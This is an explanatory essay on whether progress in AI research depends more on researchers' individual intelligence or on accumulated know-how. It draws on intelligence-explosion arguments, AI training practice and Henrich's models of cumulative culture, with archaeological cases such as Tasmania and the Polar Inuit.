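# Is AI research progress limited by individual intelligence or by accumulated know-how?

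## The question and the terms it uses

Artificial intelligence (AI) research aims to make AI systems more capable by devising algorithms, collecting data, running experiments, and writing the code for all of this. People used to do nearly all of this work. AI systems now do a growing share, and some companies are trying to build an automated researcher, an AI system that does a human AI researcher's job with little or no human help. Forecasts of what would happen if they succeeded differ enormously. Much of the disagreement is about what limits AI research today, which could be a shortage of intelligence or the slow growth of everything that intelligent researchers rely on.

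### Two pictures of progress

One view, which might be called the ability picture, is that progress comes from able minds, so abler or more numerous artificial minds would make it much faster. The British statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computers, described an early version in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). He imagined building a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby Newton. People would educate it, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and cheaper successor. Science would then develop explosively. Good's guess for the date was 1978. One of the volume's associate editors added in brackets that human scientists might keep an advantage on some very hard problems, because they draw on "experiences that are not translatable into machine language". The editor was thinking of psychical research, but the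 objection applies much more widely.

The better-known version is a paragraph in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). It defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

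Good thought the intelligence explosion was unquestionable. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky asked what returns a system gets when it uses its intelligence to improve its intelligence. He borrowed a number from nuclear physics, *k*, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron in a pile of uranium leads to. If *k* is below one, the reaction dies out. If it is slightly above one, the reaction grows steadily, and if it is far above one, the reaction explodes. Yudkowsky argued that the equivalent number for AI is probably large, because evolution, a blind and inefficient process, did not need ever longer intervals for each improvement in the hominid brain. He also argued that people went on to invent farming, science and computers without being able to use any of the gains to make their brains bigger or faster, as an AI could.

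The current form of the argument is more about a workforce than about one machine redesigning itself. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, define an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI advances into months or less. (Their co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic.) AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce, which produces better AI systems, which enlarge the workforce again. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI systems do expert-level research at today's running costs, a single leading developer's computers could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers.

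In the stock picture, even the most able minds draw on a stock of knowledge and equipment that many people built up over a long time, and that stock grows slowly. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich, whose theory a later section covers, told Harvard Magazine that human brilliance emerges from sharing information across communities and generations. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) applies the idea to AI. It argues that earlier leaps in intelligence came from language, writing, law and bureaucracy, without any upgrade to the individual brain. One of its examples is a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding what the accounting system did for the economy.

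Evans and colleagues expect another explosion, this time from billions of people and AI agents working together, so they do not conclude that AI progress will be slow. Anyone who argues that automated researchers will not speed up progress much because progress comes from the stock must therefore also assume that those researchers cannot make the stock itself grow quickly.

Yudkowsky had already considered the role of accumulated knowledge, under the heading of one-time gains. Humans may have reached the Moon when chimpanzees did not mainly because there are many humans and they share what they know. If so, a brain better than ours might not bring another jump of that size. Yudkowsky granted that our ancestors had crossed thresholds of this kind, but doubted that all the big ones were in the past. AIs that could copy themselves and transfer whole skills might share knowledge far better than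 people do.

### How developers build an AI model

A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, is a program with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training sets those numbers by having the model predict large amounts of text. Hugging Face, a company that publishes open models, gives an unusually frank account of this process in *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025). The playbook describes the making of SmolLM3, a small model with 3 billion parameters, trained on 11 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words).

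A team starts with an idea, such as a different mixture of training texts. It tests the idea in a small experiment, called an ablation, by training a small or briefly trained model with the change and comparing it with one without. If the change helps, the team adopts it and tests the next idea on top. It commits to the large training run, which at the leading companies can take three months or more, only after many such rounds. The team then evaluates the finished model on test problems and draws new ideas from the results. Small experiments can mislead, as Hugging Face found when some promising changes did not carry over to full scale. The SmolLM3 team had to restart its large run after a trillion tokens.

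Most of the compute (processing power) used in AI research goes into exploration. Denain and Wu (2026) estimated in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024 and that only 9.6% of it paid for the final training runs of released models. For two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, the shares were 22.6% and 12.3%. The rest went to experiments, generating artificial training data, and models that were never released.

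### What is in the stock

It helps to divide the stock into four parts, because they grow at very different speeds.

Codified knowledge is knowledge recorded in text, code, data or drawings that a stranger can use. In AI, it includes published model designs and the standard software for training. Hardly anyone starts without it. Hugging Face says that starting fresh "means rediscovering every problem yourself". Alibaba's Qwen team began with the architecture of Meta's Llama, and the Chinese model Kimi K2 began with that of DeepSeek-V3.

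Tacit knowledge is know-how that people use but have not written down, or cannot fully put into words. Hugging Face complains that research reports leave out the late-night debugging, the sudden jumps in a model's error rate, and the faults that spoil a run without stopping it. Someone who has dealt with a few of these problems can recognise the next one. *What Papers Don't Tell You* (2026), a study of how AI systems reproduce machine-learning papers, defines tacit knowledge more strictly, as the decisions that a paper alone does not determine but that a reader can recover with more information. The reader may find that information in the code of related papers, or may have to run the program and watch what happens, or compare many people's versions to learn the field's habits. This definition excludes know-how that cannot be put into words at all, but it does suggest that a lot of tacit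 knowledge can be recovered with enough effort.

Experimental results are records of what happened when somebody tried something. They need their own category because they are hard to predict by thinking alone. For example, training on a large collection of scientific papers does not reliably produce better models and can make small ones worse, even though one would expect the papers to be excellent training text. Learning this took compute and time. A published result becomes codified knowledge, but a company can also keep its results to itself, including its failures.

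Infrastructure means chips, data centres and the electricity to run them. A data centre can't be copied like a file, and better hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction, so Chan and colleagues concentrate on software.

Individual intelligence here means the ability to solve new problems with the stock held fixed. If two researchers have the same papers, logs of past experiments, training and chips, the one who solves more unfamiliar problems is more intelligent. This definition is hard to apply to language models, which have already absorbed a large part of the codified stock as training text. When a new model beats an old one, it may reason better or it may just know more. Research taste is also hard to classify. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of AI systems against human experts, describes it as deciding which problems are worth solving, which experiments are worth running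 and what to conclude from the results. A person's good taste might come from talent or from having seen many experiments fail.

A million copies of one automated researcher are individually no more intelligent than a single copy. How much the extra copies add depends on parallelizability, which is how far researchers can split the work into useful tasks, do them at the same time and recombine the results. Yudkowsky, who quotes the programmers' saying that nine women can't have a baby in one month, expected additional minds to help less than faster or larger ones, and better-designed minds to help most.

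### Indispensable inputs and bottlenecks

Both views are compatible with the claim that AI research would collapse without its stock of know-how. That claim makes know-how indispensable, meaning that nothing gets done without it, but not necessarily the bottleneck. An input is the bottleneck if its scarcity limits progress now, so that adding more of the other inputs helps little.

Yudkowsky gives an example in which every meal needs one hot dog and one bun. Each bun takes one unit of work, but the first hot dog takes one unit, the second two, the third three, and so on. Nine meals therefore take 54 units of work, 45 for the hot dogs and 9 for the buns. Even though every meal needs a bun, getting the buns without any work would not allow a tenth meal from the same 54 units, because ten hot dogs alone take 55.

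An imaginary AI laboratory has a reliable training recipe, full of unwritten tricks, and its experiments would be meaningless without this recipe. The laboratory has enough chips to test a hundred ideas a month, but its staff come up with only ten worth testing. Know-how is essential here, but ability is still the bottleneck, because researchers who thought of twice as many equally good ideas would double the rate of progress. More ideas would continue to speed up progress until they reached a hundred a month, when chips would become the bottleneck.

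Suppose instead that the laboratory has just moved to a new kind of chip, and its long training runs keep crashing. There are ten faults. Each appears only after two weeks of running and must be fixed before the next can appear. The staff need one day to diagnose each fault, so finding and fixing them all takes 150 days, of which 140 are spent waiting. A genius who diagnosed every fault instantly would save ten days, about 7%. The laboratory lacks experience with the chip, and can gain it only as fast as the faults appear. The general rule, known in computer science as Amdahl's law, is that speeding up one part of a process can save no more than the time that part takes.

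One objection is that a very able team might devise a test that provokes all ten faults in an afternoon, instead of waiting for them to appear. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about AI in general. An intelligent agent looks for a way around whatever slows it down, whereas a pile of uranium does nothing about the rod that slows it down. I think the two pictures differ mainly on whether ability can shorten the acquisition of know-how itself. If it can, ability matters much more.

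One common argument is that no individual could have invented some technology alone. If true, this shows that accumulated know-how was necessary, but not that it was the bottleneck. Evidence of a bottleneck would be cases where ability rose but progress did not speed up, or where know-how grew and progress followed without any change in ability.

### What each answer predicts

If ability is the bottleneck, progress should accelerate soon after research is automated and keep accelerating. Chan and colleagues use estimates of past AI progress to calculate that the pace could rise tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation if no other bottleneck emerged. The possible bottlenecks they name are diminishing returns, limits on compute and data, tasks that are hard to automate, and slow processes such as long training runs. They don't list unwritten know-how separately, though it could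 well be part of what makes some tasks hard to automate, and they concede that they lack data on such tasks.

On the stock picture, one would expect a burst of progress while automated researchers exploit existing results and chips. After that, the pace would depend on the slowest-growing part of the stock. If that part is data centres, the wait could last years. If it is tacit knowledge, the wait might be short, provided one automated researcher can learn it and then copy itself. The early months may not show which of the two pictures is right. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of AI researchers, policy experts and forecasters, found that people who expect fast progress and people who expect slow progress can each explain away contrary evidence. The first group can treat an obstacle as a temporary flaw in the tools, and the second can treat a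 run of successes as the easy part.

The pictures also imply different prospects for newcomers. If ability is what counts, a new company with clever staff, or capable rented models, and enough chips should catch up quickly. It might also catch up quickly if the leaders' codified knowledge and experimental results leak out. Denain and Wu list several ways this happens, from publications and rumours to training on a leading model's output. They reason that followers could then skip many experiments and spend a larger share of their compute on final training runs. MiniMax's share fits that and Z.ai's does not, but estimates for only three companies, with wide margins of error, cannot settle the question. If tacit knowledge is what counts, catching up should be slow and depend on hiring people who have done the work before. Hugging Face's experience offers some support for both views. It thinks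 two or three people with enough compute could now train a model like Llama 3, which suggests that much of the know-how has spread. But it also calls training a "learning-by-doing discipline", in which the teams that train most often improve fastest.

Finally, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) should fail differently depending on whether they lack intelligence or know-how. An agent that lacks intelligence would run competent experiments on dull or mistaken questions, and a more intelligent model with the same materials would do better. An agent that lacks know-how would make a sensible plan but fail on some detail nobody wrote down, and the same model would succeed if it had an experienced researcher's notes. Many real failures fit either description. For example, Chan and colleagues mention that OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks from the company's own research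 that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. Those researchers may reason better about the fault, or they may have seen something like it before. Finding out would require giving the model their notes and changing nothing else.

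## Mathematical models of how groups gain and lose skills

An experienced researcher's notes help only if somebody can learn from them, and people usually lose something when they pass a skill on. Groups nevertheless build up skills and tools that no member could have invented alone, which anthropologists call cumulative culture. In the best-known model of how this works, Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, argued that the number of people who learn from one another makes up for the losses. He wanted to explain why Tasmanians lost tools after rising seas cut them off from Australia, but the mathematics applies to any skill that people learn imperfectly from others.

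### Copying the best archer

Henrich (2006), in *Understanding Cultural Evolutionary Models*, illustrated the idea with an archery school. A grandmaster who scores 150 in an examination trains 1,000 novices, most of whom score far lower, typically about 30. The best graduate then becomes the next grandmaster. Henrich asked what would happen if this continued for years, and what would happen if the class shrank to 10, but left the calculations to the reader.

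In the model, every learner copies the most skilled person of the previous generation. The most common result falls short of that person's skill by α (alpha), which is 120 points in the archery school. Results scatter around the most common one with a width β (beta), here 20 points, because some pupils misunderstand more than others and a few find improvements by accident. Henrich assumed that the scatter follows a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long upper tail.

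The expected best of *N* draws from a Gumbel distribution lies β(0.577 + ln *N*) above the distribution's peak. The best of 1,000 graduates should therefore score 30 + 20 × (0.577 + 6.908), or about 180. That is 30 points more than the old grandmaster, even though only two or three graduates beat the grandmaster's score. The best of 10 graduates should score only about 88, a loss of 62 points.

Since each generation has the same spread of skill as the last, the average moves up or down by the same amount as the best. This gives Henrich's formula:

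Change in average skill per generation = −α + β(0.577 + ln *N*)

The first term is the loss from poor copying, and the second is the gain from having many different results to choose from. The two cancel out at a critical number of learners, *N*\* = exp(α/β − 0.577), which is about 227 for the archery school. The school declines with fewer pupils and improves with more.

Skills that are harder to copy have a higher ratio of α to β, and the group size needed to maintain a skill grows exponentially with this ratio. A craft with a ratio of 7 needs about 616 learners to avoid decline, while one with a ratio of 9 needs about 4,550. The table gives the change in average skill per generation for both crafts, in units of β.

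| Learners | Easier craft (α/β = 7) | Harder craft (α/β = 9) |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | −0.2 | −2.2 |
| 1,000 | +0.5 | −1.5 |
| 5,000 | +2.1 | +0.1 |
| 50,000 | +4.4 | +2.4 |

If a group of 5,000 learners shrinks to 1,000, its members keep improving the easier craft, though more slowly, while they gradually lose the harder one.

The gains grow only with the logarithm of *N* because, in the upper tail, a result that is better by β is about 2.7 times as rare. A group therefore needs about 2.7 times as many learners to expect one. Going from 100 learners to 1,000 adds 2.3β to each generation's progress, the same amount as going from 100,000 to a million.

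### What the formula implies about ability

In a small group, a lone genius's skill is soon lost. Suppose an archer in the school of 10 reaches 300 points. The best pupil should reach about 238, and the best pupils in the next three generations about 175, 113 and 50. Henrich concluded that people in a small population could repeatedly invent a valuable skill and lose it each time. In the school of 1,000, the same archer's successors would beat 300.

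Henrich assumed that all human groups have the same inborn abilities, so his model cannot show that a lasting rise in everyone's ability would be unimportant. Ability looks rather powerful in his formula, where cutting learners' typical loss, α, from 9β to 7β helps a group as much as multiplying its size by 7.4. But α depends on the craft and the teaching as well as on the learner, so better notes might reduce it just as much as greater ability would.

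The group also improves faster when pupils differ more in what they take from the same lesson. If they all make the same mistakes, β is small and no pupil becomes more skilled than the teacher.

A craft gets easier to copy as it gets cruder, so α falls until the decline stops. Henrich therefore expected a shrunken population to settle at a simpler set of tools instead of losing everything. Presumably α also rises as a craft becomes more sophisticated, which would limit how sophisticated any population's crafts can become. A thousand learners could sustain a craft with an α of up to 7.5β, and a million could sustain one with an α of up to 14.4β. Mesoudi (2011), in *Variable Cultural Acquisition Costs Constrain Cumulative Cultural Evolution*, added another limit to the model, the effort of learning what earlier generations knew, which grows as knowledge accumulates.

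### Connected groups

*N* is the number of people who learn a craft from the same connected pool of people, which can be very different from the size of a village or a nation. Henrich, for example, started with an estimate of 4,000 Tasmanians and excluded children, older people and the sex that did not practise the craft, which left about 800 learners.

*Late Pleistocene Demography and the Appearance of Modern Human Behavior* (Powell, Shennan and Thomas, 2009) studied connection between groups directly, by simulating groups scattered over a landscape, with people migrating between them, for 100 generations. Each child learned first from a parent and could then learn from a more skilled adult, and was more likely to choose adults with a larger skill advantage. Density mattered much more than the number of groups, which made little difference beyond about 50. When one half of the landscape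 was ten times as dense as the other, people in the denser half stayed more skilled, even though people could cross the border. Longer-range migration had a similar effect to higher density. Migrants widen the range of skill within a group, which gives learners better people to copy. The benefit was greatest for the hardest skills.

Powell and colleagues used the model to explain when art, ornaments and finer tools appeared in different parts of the world. They took Europe's population density 45,000 years ago, estimated from genetic data, as the critical value. Sub-Saharan Africa would have reached that density about 101,000 years ago, which roughly fits the earliest African finds, but the calculated date for southern Asia is some 20,000 years earlier than the finds there. The genetic data also show no fall in population that could explain why such objects then disappeared from the African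 record for tens of thousands of years. Powell and colleagues suggested reasons for both mismatches, such as populations too fragmented to learn from one another, but these are extra assumptions.

### Can everyone find the best teacher?

Henrich's model assumes that everyone learns from the most skilled member of the population, though nobody in a real population can reliably find and copy that person. Henrich admitted that the assumption was unrealistic but defended it because it worked against his conclusion that small populations lose skills. If they do so even when everyone learns from the best person available, they will lose skills faster when people choose worse teachers.

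Krist Vaesen accepted this defence for losses of skill but not for gains, because a model meant to explain why skills grew makes growth too easy if its learners are very good at choosing teachers. In *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography* (2012), he reran the simulation by Powell and colleagues with less selective learners. When children picked their second teacher at random, population size mattered only in very small populations. When children were conformists who preferred adults of ordinary skill, population size did not matter at all. Even with the original, selective learners, populations of 250 and 1,000 could sustain almost the same level of skill.

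Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, replied that people do not learn purely at random or purely by conforming. Henrich's 2004 paper already included a version of the model in which a fraction *p* of learners copy the best person and the rest copy their parents. This multiplies the whole rate of change by *p*, which slows progress but leaves the critical population the same unless *p* is zero. The equation assumes that people lose no skill on average when they copy a parent. If they did, the critical population would be larger. Henrich and colleagues also cited three experiments in which participants could follow either the majority or the most successful person. In two, people preferred to follow the most successful person, and in the third, the choice depended on the person and the task. People can also combine the strategies, as when a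 young hunter picks out the three best hunters and does what most of them do.

This is a good answer to the claim that population size has no effect, because even a little selective copying restores the effect. But it does not remove the plateau above 250, which Vaesen found using the same kind of selective learner that Henrich and colleagues defend. The plateau probably occurs because extra people raise the level of the very best performer but hardly change the level of a typical good teacher. Population growth beyond that point therefore helps only if learners can find the best performers.

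### Does skill follow a Gumbel curve?

The size of the benefit also depends on the shape of the curve. Henrich chose the Gumbel distribution because it approximates the distribution of the highest values from repeated samples, and he got the same pattern with a symmetrical logistic distribution. Vaesen objected that starting from a normal distribution (the bell curve) leads to a different Gumbel curve, so the choice of distribution still matters. When he used the normal distribution in Henrich's model, shrinking populations still lost skills, but somewhat less readily.

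Going from 1,000 learners to 10,000 raises the expected best result by 2.3β on a Gumbel curve, but by only about 0.8β on a normal curve with the same overall spread, because extreme results are much rarer on the normal curve. Vaesen called the true distribution of skills such as arrow-making an open empirical question. The formula's predictions of what a very large population could achieve therefore depend on the far end of a curve whose shape is uncertain.

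### Is skill one number?

The model also puts every craft on a single scale, from worse to better. One critic thought Henrich should have separated knowledge from physical technique. Henrich showed that each could have its own equation of the same form. The craft would then be limited by whichever of the two was passed on less well, relative to how strongly people preferred to learn from those who were good at it.

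A more serious problem is that the parts of a technology depend on one another. The economist Herbert Simon called a system complex if it has many parts that interact in complicated ways, so that improving one can spoil another. In *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture* (2014), Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes found that population size matters much less when models use Simon's definition. They added that we cannot determine from the available evidence which definition is right. Such interactions matter in AI research, where, for example, a change to the training data can undo the benefit of a change to the model.

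Because the 2004 model measures skill on a single scale, it also leaves out the danger of everyone copying the same leader. On one scale, whoever is ahead today is always the right person to copy. But many problems have several solutions, and the one that looks best early on may have less room for improvement. *What Makes Us Smart?* (Henrich and Muthukrishna, 2023) gives the example of electric cars, which made up over a third of American car production in 1900 but almost disappeared after Ford's cheap Model T appeared in 1908. It concludes that bigger populations are generally better, but that there is a best level of connection, beyond which everyone adopts the first good solution and stops developing the others.

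### When ability evolves too

Henrich's formula holds ability constant. Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues (2018), in *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, let ability evolve together with culture. They simulated 50 groups, each starting with 10 individuals, for 200,000 generations, or roughly five to six million years of human evolution. A larger brain can hold more useful knowledge, but doubling its size quadruples the maximum risk of death, and only knowledge lowers that risk. Individuals can acquire knowledge by working things out for themselves or by learning from others, and their genes influence which they do. Groups with more knowledge can support more members.

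In a simulation by Muthukrishna and colleagues, species relied mainly on individual learning under most conditions. Heavy reliance on social learning, as in humans, evolved only in a narrow range of conditions. It required accurate copying and knowledge worth copying. There was little to copy at first, until individual learners with growing brains built up a stock of knowledge. Being good at learning from others then became an advantage. This social learning enlarged the stock of knowledge and the groups, which in turn favoured still larger brains.

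They compared the simulated species with real primates. Among simulated species that relied mainly on social learning, the correlation between brain size and group size was 0.72 (a perfect correlation is 1), against 0.48 to 0.61 in primates. The correlation between brain size and the length of the juvenile period was much further off, at 0.17 in the simulation and 0.61 in primates, though the two measures of that period differ. Scientists already knew these primate correlations, and other theories also explain some of them, so the agreement is only modest support for the model. The simulated correlation between brain size and group size also results partly from the assumption that knowledge lets groups grow.

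If the model is roughly right, asking whether human success came from intelligence or from accumulated knowledge is a bit misleading, because each made the other worth having. However, the model's timescale doesn't carry over to AI, because the simulated species took thousands of generations to evolve a larger brain, whereas a company can train a larger AI model in months.

### When old knowledge goes out of date

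Accumulated knowledge can stop being useful when the environment changes. Models dating back to work by Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson in the 1980s compare three ways of getting the right behaviour: inheriting it genetically, learning it from others, and working it out alone. In these models, genetic inheritance works best when the environment changes slowly, social learning when it changes at a moderate rate, and individual learning when it changes fast.

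To see why, suppose the right behaviour earns 10 points. Working it out subtracts 3, copying it subtracts 1, and inheriting it subtracts nothing. An individual learner always has the right behaviour and nets 7. A copier learns from an individual learner of the previous generation, so it is wrong for one generation after each change. Natural selection takes 100 generations to catch up.

| Environment changes every | Genes | Copying | Working it out |
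|---|---|---|---|
| 2 generations | 0 | 4 | 7 |
| 100 generations | 0 | 8.9 | 7 |
| 10,000 generations | 9.9 | 9.0 | 7 |

Copying does well here only because other people are still learning for themselves. If everyone copied, nobody would discover that the world had changed. In Henrich's model, copiers do produce something new, since a few of their errors are improvements, but even a large population of copiers can spend generations perfecting a skill that is no longer useful.

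AI research changes quickly, and a new kind of chip can make a laboratory's tricks useless. When that happens, the ability to work things out from scratch becomes more important relative to experience. How much this favours automated researchers depends on how much know-how carries over from one generation of technology to the next.

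## The archaeological and ethnographic record

Henrich's model shows how a group could lose skills while its members stay as able as ever. Archaeologists and anthropologists debate whether this has happened, and they argue most about the case that prompted the model.

### Tasmania

People walked to Tasmania about 34,000 years ago, when dry land still joined it to Australia. The sea rose over the land bridge between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago and left a strait 200 kilometres wide. According to Henrich, the Tasmanians' toolkit had about 24 items when Europeans began arriving in the eighteenth century. They hunted with one-piece spears, throwing clubs and rocks. Aboriginal Australians across the strait had nearly all of these tools and hundreds more, including boomerangs, spear-throwers, nets and sewn bark canoes.

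After the sea rose, mainlanders may have invented some of the tools that Tasmanians lacked, so a missing tool was not necessarily lost. The best evidence of loss comes from bone tools, which Tasmanians were making at least 18,000 years ago. At Rocky Cape, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools from 7,000 years ago, one for every 15 from 4,000 years ago, and none from after about 3,500 years ago. Wear marks suggest that people used some of the bone tools to make warm clothing. The Tasmanians whom Europeans met wore loose wallaby skins and greased their bare skin against the cold.

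Fish bones also disappear from the record about 3,800 years ago, although fish had earlier supplied perhaps a fifth of the meat. The archaeologist Rhys Jones (1978) quoted a colonial author who wrote in 1819 that Tasmanians knew nothing of fishing, and other early visitors described the Tasmanians' disgust when Europeans offered them fish. Seal bones continue into the later layers without fish bones, which counts against one sceptic's suggestion that the older fish bones came from the guts of butchered seals and that nobody had ever fished.

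Jones called the process a "slow strangulation of the mind", but Henrich rejected this view. Tasmanian stone tools improved slightly over the same period, as Henrich's model predicts for easier crafts.

The timing fits the model less well. Bone tools remained in use for about 260 generations (at 25 years each) after the land bridge disappeared, whereas in the model a group well below its critical size loses a craft much faster. Either the population was only very slightly below the critical size, or most people learned from their parents, which slows the change, or there is another explanation.

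Several archaeologists think the Tasmanians gave up what they didn't need. Grease may have protected them better than clothing, and seals and seabirds may have been better food than fish. The anthropologist Dwight Read argued that their simple tools were adequate for the way they lived. Henrich replied by comparing them with people in similar places. Tierra del Fuego, at the tip of South America, is colder than Tasmania but has similar winds and plants, and people there also lived largely on seals, shellfish and birds. Yet they had bows, nets, barbed spears, bone tools, sewn capes and canoes with paddles, and making one kind of arrow took them 14 steps and seven tools. They were at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and kept in contact with peoples to the north. The Tiwi, about 5,500 people on two tropical islands off northern Australia, had little contact with the mainland, and their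 tools for getting food were as simple as the Tasmanians'.

These comparisons make cold an unlikely explanation. They are weaker evidence for isolation, because the three societies differ in many other ways that could also be the cause.

In *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) challenged the basis of the Tasmanian case. By their count, the only artefact that Tasmanians are known to have stopped making was the bone point, which was easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. Tasmanians kept harder skills, such as weaving baskets, mining ochre and building waterproof shelters and seaworthy bark canoes. If isolation destroys the hardest skills first, they should have lost these before bone points.

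The two sides disagree even about the canoes, which Henrich described as crude rafts that women pulled along by swimming beside them in cold water. He and his colleagues also replied that a bone tool should be judged by everything it was used for, since a simple point may have been one step in making a complex fitted cloak. That is plausible, but it relies on an inference about clothing that archaeologists cannot dig up. It seems secure that an isolated people stopped making a useful kind of tool and did not start again for more than 3,000 years. The claim that they lost it because there were too few of them is much less secure.

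### Losing the experts

The Polar Inuit of north-western Greenland lost more than the Tasmanians, and much faster. The explorers Elisha Kane and Isaac Hayes wintered with them in 1853 and 1861 and saw no kayaks, bows and arrows or leisters (pronged fishing spears). Their snow houses lacked the long entrances that other Inuit built to keep heat in. They could not hunt caribou, could hunt seals for only part of the year, and caught few of the plentiful char in the local streams. *A paragraph I am thinking about* (Hugh-Jones, 2016) quotes an account that attributes these losses to an epidemic in the 1820s, which apparently killed the older people who knew how to make these things. Custom required the survivors to bury the dead with their possessions, so they had no examples left to copy. The Polar Inuit relearned the skills from Inuit who arrived from Baffin Island around 1862.

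This was a sudden loss of experts rather than the slow erosion described by Henrich's formula, and it is better evidence about tacit knowledge than about population size. Anyone who had been a child in the 1820s would have seen a kayak and known what it was for, but for about forty years nobody managed to build one. The group took up the old tools again when they met people who could make them, which counts against the idea that the tools had stopped being useful. However, the story depends on a few travellers' reports, and the epidemic is partly a reconstruction.

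An object can preserve some of the know-how when the teachers are gone, but the Polar Inuit had buried their specimens. Henrich and colleagues describe a weaving technique from Tonga that impressed Captain Cook's expedition and later died out there. A tattered specimen survived in a museum, and weavers used it to begin reconstructing the method. Henrich and colleagues also mention Netsilik Inuit hunters in Arctic Canada who made saws out of antler after seeing those of European explorers.

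The Tongan revival also gave Bell a rare chance to measure the quantities in Henrich's formula. Bell recorded how well women learned the technique from their instructors. Their skills followed a Gumbel curve, as Henrich had assumed, which eases the doubts about the curve's shape for at least this one craft. Bell's estimates of α and β suggested that the weavers could lose the craft if their instructors were not skilled enough.

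Other islanders lost technology that they almost certainly still needed. The people of the Torres Islands in Vanuatu must have arrived in seaworthy canoes, but by the early twentieth century they had only bamboo catamarans, which were useless for fishing and too flimsy for travel beyond the island group. Their neighbours in the Banks Islands had also lost canoes, and by the mid-nineteenth century were gradually learning to build them again, though not as well as before. Both places had the raw materials for canoes. Henrich admitted that the reports are too sketchy to favour any one explanation for the losses.

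### Explorers and cassava

In those cases, people lost know-how that their ancestors had. Henrich's book *The Secret of Our Success* also discusses capable adults who arrived somewhere without the local know-how and had to work it out. Its best-known example is Sir John Franklin's Arctic expedition. Ice trapped his two ships near King William Island in 1846, and all 129 men died in a region where Netsilik Inuit had long raised families.

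Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* of Henrich's book lists some of what the men would have needed to know. To keep a fire, you have to carve a lamp from soapstone, render oil from blubber, and make a wick from a particular kind of moss. Pack ice is too salty to drink, but old sea ice has lost most of its salt, and you can recognise it by its colour and texture. Each step is simple once somebody has shown you, but there are dozens of them, and a mistake in one can kill you.

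More than half a century later, the Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the same island. He learned from the Netsilik how to dress and travel and went on to complete the Northwest Passage. His expedition differed from Franklin's in more than its teachers. Amundsen had six companions to feed, while Franklin's officers had more than a hundred men, many of them probably sick, on a coast that might not have supported that many hunters, however skilled. The comparison shows that intelligence and European equipment were not enough within two or three years, but not what healthy people could have worked out in ten.

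Cassava, a starchy root, is a cleaner example because people had centuries to learn how to process it. Bitter varieties release cyanide. In the Colombian Amazon, Tukanoan women scrape, grate and wash the roots, boil the liquid, and leave the solids for two more days before baking them. Boiling alone removes most of the bitterness and prevents immediate illness, but the remaining cyanide does its damage over years, so it is hard to see why much of the other work is needed. Portuguese traders took the plant to Africa without the method. Some African communities developed good methods themselves, but chronic cyanide poisoning was still a problem in others hundreds of years later.

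A more intelligent cook would not necessarily have done better, and might have been more likely to notice that the extra steps make no visible difference and drop them. The cook lacked feedback, whereas a chemist who could measure cyanide could compare several methods within days without any more natural ability. Cassava is therefore evidence that ability achieves little when results are slow and hard to see, and that the right instrument, which is itself part of accumulated know-how, can replace generations of trial and error.

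### Counting tools

Single cases are easy to pick selectively, so anthropologists have also compared many societies at once. *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* (Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd, 2010) compared island societies. Two earlier comparisons had found no effect of population, but they used groups on continents, where nobody knew how much contact the groups had with their neighbours. Islands have clearer boundaries. Kline and Boyd also looked only at tools for getting food from the sea, so that the groups were all solving similar problems.

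Researchers counted the tools that ten island peoples had around the time of early European contact, and the working parts in each tool. The science writer Matt Ridley gives examples from both ends of the scale: a stick for prying clams off a reef, which counts as one part, and a bamboo crab trap with a baited lever, which counts as 16.

| Island group | Population | Contact with other islands | Tools |
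|---|---|---|---|
| Malekula | 1,100 | Low | 13 |
| Tikopia | 1,500 | Low | 22 |
| Santa Cruz | 3,600 | Low | 24 |
| Yap | 4,791 | High | 43 |
| Lau Fiji | 7,400 | High | 33 |
| Trobriand | 8,000 | High | 19 |
| Chuuk | 9,200 | High | 40 |
| Manus | 13,000 | Low | 28 |
| Tonga | 17,500 | High | 55 |
| Hawaii | 275,000 | Low | 71 |

Larger populations had more tools, and their tools tended to have more parts. The gains diminish as population grows, as in Henrich's formula. Hawaii had 250 times as many people as Malekula but only about five and a half times as many tools. The correlation between the number of tools and the logarithm of population is about 0.86, or 0.68 without Hawaii. Contact may matter too, since well-connected Yap had far more tools than Santa Cruz, which was only slightly smaller. But the Trobriand Islands, which were larger than both and also well connected, had fewer tools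 than either. According to RDocumentation, an online guide to statistical software, the data set records contact only as low or high, so it can't show much more about the effect of contact. Good fishing tools may also have fed larger populations, in which case some of the correlation reflects the effect of tools on population.

The archaeologist Mark Collard and colleagues tested a different explanation, environmental risk. Where a failed hunt can mean starvation, people have a strong reason to make specialised tools that rarely fail, and these tend to have more parts. In one test, described in the review *Tool use as adaptation*, risk predicted the toolkits of North American hunter-gatherers of the sixteenth to eighteenth centuries better than population did. Read came to a similar view in *Population Size Does Not Predict Artifact Complexity* (2012) after reanalysing the data from Tasmania,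 the Arctic and the Pacific islands. The Arctic is hard to reconcile with Henrich's account, because small groups there maintained some of the most elaborate tools of any hunter-gatherers.

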